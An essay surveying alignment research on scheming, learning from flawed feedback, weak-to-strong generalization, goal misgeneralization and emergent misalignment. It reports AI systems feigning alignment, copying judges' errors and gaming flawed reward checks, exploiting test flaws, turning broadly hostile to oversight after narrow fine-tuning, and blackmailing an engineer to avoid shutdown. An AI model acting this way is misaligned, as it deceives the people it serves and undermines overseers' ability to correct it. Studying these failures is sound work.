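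The hazy argument is most defensible as a statement of uncertainty. Belrose and Pope construct a hazy argument for overfitting as well, and point out that its conclusion is false. But someone who had never seen a trained network could reasonably have taken overfitting seriously, then changed their mind after seeing the results. A hazy argument can justify looking for evidence even if it can't be used to predict what the evidence will be. It can't establish how probable scheming is, which Carlsmith puts at about 25 percent and Belrose and Pope at perhaps 0.1 percent.

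### Is an unintended goal cheaper to represent?

Carlsmith treats the argument from simplicity separately. If training favors simple solutions, and very many goals would lead a system to scheme, then one of those goals is probably simpler than the intended one. The argument depends on the simplest goal of each kind, not on how many goals there are.

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, though that length depends on the language chosen. He prefers to measure the number of weights the network itself uses, because a network that uses fewer weights to represent its goal has more left for earning reward. He warns against calling a goal simple merely because it is probable, since that would make it true by definition that simple goals are more likely.

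Belrose and Pope share that last concern and offer another comparison with overfitting. They argue that a network that gives the same answer to every new problem seems simpler than one that can add, so a preference for simplicity would predict overfitting too. This comparison is weaker than their first because such a network would also have to store the answers to its 992 training problems, which would probably take more space than a short rule for addition.

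A preference for simplicity may also help less with goals than with facts. Carlsmith points out that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a system's goals to match. The usual explanation of why simplicity helps prediction therefore gives no reason to expect the simplest goal to be the right one.

To estimate how many weights a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer trained to be honest still needs the concept of honesty to appear honest, so a simpler goal saves only whatever weights make a concept serve as a goal.

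Hubinger describes this as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever a certain concept refers to. If a model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal has an extremely short label saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith compares this saving with the extra computation that a schemer's reasoning requires. If a schemer spends ten of its 10,000 successive steps of computation on deciding to play along, that is 0.1 percent of the total. He guesses that this extra computation would matter more than the saved parameters, and he gives the simplicity argument little weight beyond what he already gives the counting argument.

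The comparison assumes that simplicity matters because a model can use spare weights to earn more reward, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling. If training also favors simplicity regardless of its effect on reward, so that each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable. A difference too small to affect performance could then determine which of two equally rewarded goals the model learns.

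If training favored simplicity strongly enough, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, then training on gold coins would produce a system that pursues hydrogen, even if hydrogen never appeared in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. Goals prominent in training might instead be easier to acquire, but that would also favor the intended goal, which is especially prominent there.

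### How many bits do human values take?

AI safety researchers have long argued that human values are complex, so a system biased toward simplicity will tend to learn something else. In a recent version of this argument, *You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that following human values may require many contingent rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions, while a rough rule that complies in most training cases needs far fewer effective parameters. Even if only perfectly aligned behavior fits the training data best, a learner with limited data may learn the rough rule.

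The paper supports this with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how an ideal Bayesian learner balances accuracy against complexity. With n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the learner prefers the simpler and less accurate solution as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

Here Δλ is the extra complexity of the accurate solution, roughly the number of additional effective parameters it needs, and Δℓ is how much lower its average error is. If Δλ is 100 and Δℓ is 0.001, the learner switches to the accurate solution at about 1.4 million examples. As in the compression account of Marty and colleagues, more data doesn't move the learner away from a proxy that fits the training data equally well, because Δℓ is then zero.

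Gradient descent is not an ideal Bayesian learner, but the paper describes an experiment in which small transformers behaved similarly, moving from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. In that case, the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one was memorization, so a preference for simplicity favored the desired result.

The usual answer to the complexity argument is that a goal's description length should be measured given what the model already knows. Suppose users rate an assistant's work by pressing an approval button. The developers' intended goal is that the user gets what she wants, and the proxy is that she presses the button. The table gives invented description lengths for each.

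| What the model already knows | Intended goal | Proxy | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Proxy |
| Concepts learned from general text | 12 bits | 20 bits | Intended goal |
| The same concepts, after long training on ratings | 12 bits | 8 bits | Proxy |

In the first row, the description has to include what a person is and what it means to want something, while a button is much simpler to describe. In the other rows, the model already has both concepts, so a goal needs only a label for one of them. An efficient code gives shorter labels to more common concepts. If one in 4,096 references to concepts in text is to what someone wants, the label for that concept takes 12 bits, and if about one in a million is to an approval button, the button's label takes 20 bits. Long training on ratings might raise the button's frequency to one in 256, which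 would shorten its label to 8 bits.

If each additional bit in a goal's description halves its probability, the intended goal is 256 times as probable as the proxy in the second row, but the proxy is 16 times as probable as the intended goal in the third. The goals are the same in every row. The claims that human values are complex and that they can be specified in few bits can therefore both be true, because they assume different background knowledge.

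The pointer argument is weakened because background knowledge makes many rivals simple to specify too. A model that has the concept of what a user wants also has the concepts of what she says she wants, what people like her usually want, and what she would be pleased to hear. In most training cases these would probably lead to the same actions. What she would want if she were well informed might be closest to what the developers intended, but it takes more words to describe. Carlsmith adds that we know very little about how easily a network can turn a given concept into a goal, so our intuitions about which concepts are simple may not help.

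The intended goal may also not correspond to any single concept. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the AI forum LessWrong, observes that people value things as they picture them, including things that may not exist. It describes the main conceptual barrier to alignment as specifying what those values refer to in the real world. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, suggests giving a system the goal of cooperating with human goals, whatever they turn out to be. This could be much simpler to state than the goals themselves, but the follow-up warns that such a system might tamper with its own feedback or manipulate people. The normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary are also needed here, since someone has to decide which of the model's representations counts as what a person wants.

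### Which premises can experiments test?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short the program can be if it has access to a trained model's weights. Any such program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on this length.

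Researchers used programs to adapt three models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, to solve math problems, translate, and follow instructions. The programs contained compressed training examples, small sets of additional weights, or compressed prompts. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

Pretrained models could reach strong performance, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to perform at their best. After further training by their developers, the same models could reach strong performance with far shorter programs. This supports the general idea that later training can allow a short program to specify a complex task.

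This is only indirect evidence about values, because none of the tasks involved adopting a goal. The shortest programs found were also much longer than the pointers in Carlsmith's example, at 1.2 million bits instead of 50, though these lengths are only upper limits. More importantly, the researchers define success by a score on one distribution of inputs. If a proxy and the intended rule earn the same score on that distribution, they count as the same task. To compare the two, researchers would have to find the shortest program for each on inputs where they differ.

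Other premises are empirical too, but there is less evidence about them. Language models' sensible answers to moral questions suggest that they represent concepts such as honesty in detail. Philosophical arguments about goals can't settle whether the models have anything like a separate goal slot, because that depends on their internal structure. The disadvantage of scheming may be measurable, and Carlsmith's summary suggests that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

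Belrose and Pope think the known inductive biases of neural networks already count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Small networks do show this tendency, but it can't be strong enough to rule out every sharp change, since language models routinely change their answers when "not" is added to a question.

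Experiments can show how often a given kind of training leads to each of several goals, though they can't show which way of listing all possible goals is correct.

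## Do models learn the intention behind flawed feedback?

Developers often train a language model by rewarding answers that people, or programs standing in for them, judge to be good. These judges make mistakes, so a rule that reproduced every judgment would differ from the rule the developers intended. A model might learn the intended rule and treat the mistakes as noise, or it might learn the mistakes too.

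*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained on flawed judgments could learn either the intended rule or the judges' errors. If most judgments are right, the simplest rule that fits them may be the intended one, and a network that prefers simple functions would then learn it despite the errors. But some errors follow a pattern, and a simple rule that includes the pattern fits the judgments better. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

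### Fifty errors in 1,000 judgments

Suppose judges mark 1,000 answers as good or bad and get 50 of them wrong. As in the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the learner looks for the shortest full record of the judgments, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. The intended rule is to approve accurate answers, and it takes 200 bits to describe. (The lengths of the rules are invented.)

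If the errors are scattered at random, the corrections must identify which 50 of the 1,000 judgments are wrong. There are about 10^85 possibilities, so the list takes 282 bits and the whole record takes 482. A rule that reproduced the errors would have to contain the same list, so it would not make the record shorter. The learner therefore keeps the intended rule and makes no mistakes on new answers, even though its judges still get 5 percent of them wrong.

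Now suppose that the judges' error rate is still 5 percent, but all 50 errors are of one kind. The judges approve all 50 answers that agree with a user's false claim and judge everything else correctly. Adding "or agrees with the user" to the intended rule takes 30 bits. The longer rule needs no corrections, so the record takes 230 bits instead of 482, and the learner becomes sycophantic.

More data of this kind makes the problem worse. With 100 judgments and five such errors, the corrections take 26 bits, so the intended rule gives the shorter record. With 120 judgments and six errors, the corrections take 32 bits, which makes the sycophantic rule's record shorter.

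The sycophantic rule would also score higher than the intended rule on a test graded by the same judges, because it would match their judgments every time and the intended rule would match them only 95 percent of the time.

### Flaws that a model can trigger

In this example, the judges' flaw affects 5 percent of the data regardless of what the learner does. In reinforcement learning, the judges rate the model's own outputs, so a model that finds a rare flaw can produce outputs that trigger it often.

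Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately flawed program to check the answers. When the program made a moderate number of random errors, the models learned more slowly but reached similar final scores. The same happened when it rejected correct answers in one format, because the models stopped using that format.

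Accepting wrong answers did more damage when the models could learn what triggered the acceptance. In one test, the program accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the program made no errors. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and that a model could collapse completely even if the program had accepted very few wrong answers at first.

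Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions still scored 72.02 percent on a mathematics test, against 75.85 percent with correct rewards. Right answers still did better on average, because they earned the reward on 60 percent of the questions and wrong answers earned it on only 40 percent. But another model in the same study collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 percent of questions. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), success with noisy rewards depends mainly on what a model learned before reinforcement learning began.

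Flaws that nobody planted can have the same effect. Some language models used as judges approve answers merely because they open with a phrase that sounds like reasoning. In one experiment that trained a model with such a judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Human judgments of conduct may well contain more systematic errors, because people share many biases, and a model can learn to appeal to those biases.

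### Two reporters

A single rule that predicts what the judges will say can reproduce all of their errors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this possibility in a thought experiment.

An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any proposed series of actions. People watch the forecast and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe. But some series are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture. The predictor can forecast the fake picture only if its internal calculations somehow reflect the tampering. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people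 to be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and says that.

The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases as long as people label those cases correctly. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labels contain systematic errors, the human simulator fits them better because it makes the same errors.

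If the labels are perfect, the learner's inductive bias determines which of the two it learns. A bias toward simplicity could favor either one. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. The size of the dictionary depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits. If the predictor represents objects such as diamonds and doors, the dictionary might take 1 million bits, and the direct translator is simpler. If it represents only atoms and fields, the dictionary might take 100 million, and the human simulator is simpler. The predictor may also already contain a model of human reasoning, which the human simulator could reuse. Language models probably contain something of this kind, because they learn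 from human writing.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favor the direct translator. One way is to penalize computing time, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed for the training cases is quick to imitate, but they think a well-chosen set of harder cases might make it work. Another way is to compare answers across many similar situations and penalize inconsistencies, although a reporter might also learn to look consistent.

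The Alignment Research Center later held a prize competition for further ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would find compatible with the video.

Christiano and colleagues seem less worried about imperfect labels. Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, train another AI to point out how those people might be mistaken, and recheck any label that has an unusually large influence on the reporter. Training could also tolerate some labeling errors if it already favored the direct translator.

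Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong, so these counterexamples don't show how likely each proposal is to fail. They accept that language models may think mostly in human concepts, in which case the dictionary could be short. Whether trained models imitate their supervisors' mistakes is then partly an empirical question.

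### Strong students and weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a weak model play the part of the human judges. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

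(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent when trained on the teacher's labels, and the same student scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels instead, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90 percent.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. On predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task most like learning human values, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the weakest teacher and the strongest student.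 Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors.

These results supported the hopeful case, but further tests showed how much it depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate. When the errors were random, students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from. When the labels came from a teacher that used only some of the features available to the students, the students could reproduce its errors exactly and hardly improved on it.

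In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the teacher's labels by repeating the verdict. On average it recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with about 20 percent without the added sentence, and rewarding confidence raised this only to 4.6 percent. The student behaved like the human simulator, but the researchers had made imitation unusually easy. They warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so the main results may be too optimistic about human supervision.

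### What later work adds

Researchers have since proposed several explanations of why students outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalizes complexity more heavily, or training stops before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that too much training makes a student overfit its teacher's labels.

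Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. In the setting they analyze, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can represent.

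They also prove that unlabeled data can't always settle which teacher to trust. Two situations can look identical without correct labels yet require opposite choices. The result resembles the pairing argument behind the no free lunch theorems, but here a limited number of correct labels can resolve the uncertainty. The proofs cover only learners whose output is a linear function of their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

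Distribution shift makes the teacher's errors more dangerous. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels can then destabilize a student's learning entirely. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict which of two responses people would prefer, using a weaker model's predictions as labels. Many students did well on new examples from the same dataset but poorly on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Keeping each student's internal representations close to what they had been before this training usually helped, but one student trained this way beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on another.

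The largest improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods for a small student model with an even smaller teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 97 percent after another five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding.

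These numbers don't show that a student can find the intended rule from flawed labels alone. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, so correct labels guided their choice of method. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also exploited flaws in the tests. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. (The researchers disqualified such entries.)

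### Describing the judge to the model

Harris and colleagues take a different approach, which they call evaluation-conditioned training. They leave the flawed feedback unchanged but label each training example with a description of the judge. When the model is in use, they give it a label describing a better judge than any in the training data. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the judge and extend this to the better one. They published two small experiments in August 2026.

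The first experiment concerned political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6,300 answers to political prompts, each from one of four perspectives ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers with labels that named the perspective, then tested it with a new label that described an unbiased judge. For comparison, they trained the same model without labels and with shuffled labels, which often named the wrong perspective. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides alike in its answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts from opposite political sides.

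The second experiment was about sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label expressed s as a "suggestibility level" between 33 and 100 percent. The researchers then tested the model with the level set to 0 percent.

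| Model | Even-handed answers | False agreement with the user | Accuracy on the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

In the political experiment, training on biased answers without labels lowered the model's even-handedness by 32.2 percentage points. With correct labels, it fell by 17.2 points, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the damage. Before this training, the model was more even-handed than after either version, though it also refused to answer more often. The labels would therefore help developers who have to train on biased data, but avoiding such data would be better where possible.

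In the sycophancy experiment, the model was already sycophantic before it was trained on the flawed rewards. The untrained model's rates of false agreement and accuracy add up to 100 percent, so the false agreement rate is almost certainly a share of all the sums. Only about half the sums were wrong, so the model was already agreeing with about 95 percent of the wrong ones.

The reward rule explains why training without labels changed so little. The average value of s is 1, so a model that can't see s earns as much, on average, by agreeing with a wrong user as by correcting one. A model that can see the label does best by correcting the user whenever the level is below 67 percent. Correct answers therefore earned more at the lower levels used in training, and the model had to continue that trend in the test at 0 percent. This is easier than discovering an intention when following it never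 earned more reward.

The runs also varied widely around the average of 21.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

Both models were small by current standards, and each task was a single short exchange. In the political experiment, the grader was a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training answers, so it may have favored a familiar style. Harris and colleagues treat those results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

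They also discuss two objections to the method itself. The first is that a label may describe the judge inaccurately, and the model would then learn from the inaccuracy. They answer that describing how feedback is flawed is easier than giving feedback without flaws. The second is that a model may learn about real judges and give little weight to a description of an ideal one. They expect models to give such descriptions some weight, but say they are uncertain.

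In both experiments, the researchers knew the flaw and could name it in the label, but the SmartVault's developers wouldn't know which of their judgments were mistaken. They could write a label for a judge who sees everything that happens in the vault, but neither experiment tested whether such a label would lead a model to report the information it has.

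## How do trained values carry over to new situations?

The first experiments to show a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels varied widely, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorized route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

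This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a proxy goal after a distribution shift. It differs from a capability failure, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to cause very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

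A success rate alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding lava and monsters rather than from partly learning to seek the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

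The researchers described the agent's behavior as "run right." Other descriptions are possible, such as "head for the tall wall at the end of each level," though further tests supported "run right." The part of the agent that chose its moves had also learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location, so no single proxy governed even this small system.

### Varying the training levels

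Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and doing it in more levels improved it further.

Suppose an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55 percent of the time, about as often as the random program. If 2 percent of the training levels have such coins, the agent still collects about 99 percent of the coins. A difference of about 1 percent in reward was therefore enough to change which goal training favored.

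An agent could also have earned full reward with a more complicated rule, such as running right except in the levels where it had found the coin somewhere else. There are so many rules like this that the counting argument would give them a lot of weight. But the agents mostly learned to go for the coin, so the intended goal was probably the easiest rule left once the data ruled out the easiest proxy.

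The extra variety doesn't have to cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy had become unreliable. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data favored neither choice, so the preference for color over shape must have come from the agent's inductive bias.

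A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they use simpler features than the intended goal or offer more frequent chances to succeed, as the keys did.

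### Bad advice that spreads

Unlike these game agents, language models start with pretraining on a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can then change a model's behavior in situations that look nothing like those examples.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount the best-known case of emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on incorrect advice on many subjects, and even on apparently harmless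 data such as aesthetic preferences.

A preference for simple rules could explain why the behavior spreads. Suppose the examples all contain reckless financial advice. The rule "give reckless advice" fits them, and so does "give reckless advice about money and good advice about everything else". The second rule needs an extra condition, which the data give no reason to add because all the questions are about money. In this case, preferring the simpler, more general rule leads to the worse outcome.

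If the general solution is only one of several that training could reach, changing the training procedure might lead to a narrower one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for such a solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice while varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. Some schedules shrank the steps steadily, and others repeatedly enlarged them again, which can help training move from one solution to another. They tried 29 schedules, according to a summary of the study.

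The researchers compared runs by their training loss, which measures error on the fine-tuning examples. They found no run that fit the bad advice at least as well as another run but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. The largest difference of this kind shrank as they evaluated more answers, so much of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments with various models and datasets, broad behavior got worse as the model fit its narrow data more closely.

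This result is consistent with a preference for general solutions, and Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and others, who found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same weights. The researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have ended in the same solution, or in different ones that all cause emergent misalignment. Changing the schedule may also be a weak way to search. According to Domingues and colleagues, other researchers have reduced emergent misalignment by adding penalties or constraints to the training, so there are solutions in which the misbehavior spreads less, though they may not fit the bad examples as closely. Some of these measures only hide the problem, and the model misbehaves again when a prompt resembles its training data in some way.

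### Answer length and benign controls

Some early studies also found that a misaligned model recovers after very little training on good examples. The broad bad behavior therefore seemed to work like a single switch that a few examples could turn on or off.

Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They regularly asked it eight harmless questions and had another model grade the answers. The first round of bad advice produced emergent misalignment. The model recovered after only 40 examples of good advice and stayed well behaved even through the second round of bad advice.

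However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. One possible reason is that 40 long examples give the model more text to learn from than 40 short ones.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their length test supports this conclusion for the recovery, but they did reproduce the basic effect. The test weakens the idea of a single general switch, but it doesn't show that bad behavior stays narrow. They also saw no strong increase in compliance with openly harmful requests, so the behavior didn't spread to everything.

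Fine-tuning might also make a model seem misaligned even without bad examples. It could make the model forget some of its safety training, or muddle its answers so much that they look misaligned. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues tested this with a new benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets of bad examples. For comparison, they also trained the same models on good answers, almost always to the same prompts. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior on up to 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as a model's training data.

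A score of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the behavior, and a score of 1 means the model now always misbehaves. For example, if the rate of a behavior rises from 20 to 40 percent, the score is 0.25, because the rate rose by 20 of the 80 points it could have risen. The table gives the average scores for some behaviors.

| Behavior | After training on bad answers | After training on good answers |
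|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| False statements presented as fact | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Hostility to human oversight and control | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average of all eight behaviors | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The content of the answers therefore caused most of the gap, and fine-tuning on the same subjects and prompts was not enough to produce it. Lost ability explains little of the gap, since the models trained on bad answers lost only 1.36 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The one notable exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.275 after training on secure code. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its bad counterpart.

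Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. People wrote those answers without trying to sound like a careful assistant, so training on them may have weakened habits that the good answers in EMERGE did not weaken.

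Bad behavior spread much further in some models than in others. Ministral-3-14B had an average score of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may be partly due to the training method, which adds small sets of adjustable weights to a model and reached only some of this model's components. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

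The behaviors tended to rise together. After the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, a single factor accounted for 77.5 percent of the remaining variation. A general change in character from fine-tuning could explain this. But most of that variation is between models, so some models may just change more in response to any fine-tuning. Deception and help with weapons followed the common pattern less closely than the other behaviors.

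The eight questions that Betley and others used can miss such changes. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code they had used produced no misaligned answers to those questions on average, but it raised the score for discrimination to 0.18. Any preference for general solutions therefore depends on the model and the data, and a solution can be general without affecting every behavior equally.

### Good examples and good reasons

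Some good behavior spreads in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this in its own model, Claude.

They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the averages. A token is a short piece of text, often a word.

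| Fine-tuning examples | Amount | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

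The model in the training examples behaves well in every row, so the right action alone isn't enough to explain the differences. To get better reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to be transparent and think carefully about its role, among other things, then removed these instructions before training. Responses written with the instructions were more likely to discuss why misbehaving would be wrong, while those written without them often ignored the chance to misbehave.

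In the examples of advice, a user described a difficult situation, such as one where breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model only had to advise. In the test, the model itself faced the dilemma and could act, for example by sending emails. Despite this difference, the examples of advice worked as well as a set of text 28 times larger about dilemmas like those in the test.

The topic alone wasn't responsible for this. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. Without this last step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, only slightly below the original model's 22 percent. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The comparison between the second and third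 rows comes closer, because the dilemmas are of the same kind and the model makes the same choice in both.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of bad behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior there, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had shown a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Training on cases like the test can therefore do more harm than good, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

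The dilemmas and audits cover a limited set of situations, and the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

### How far does good training spread?

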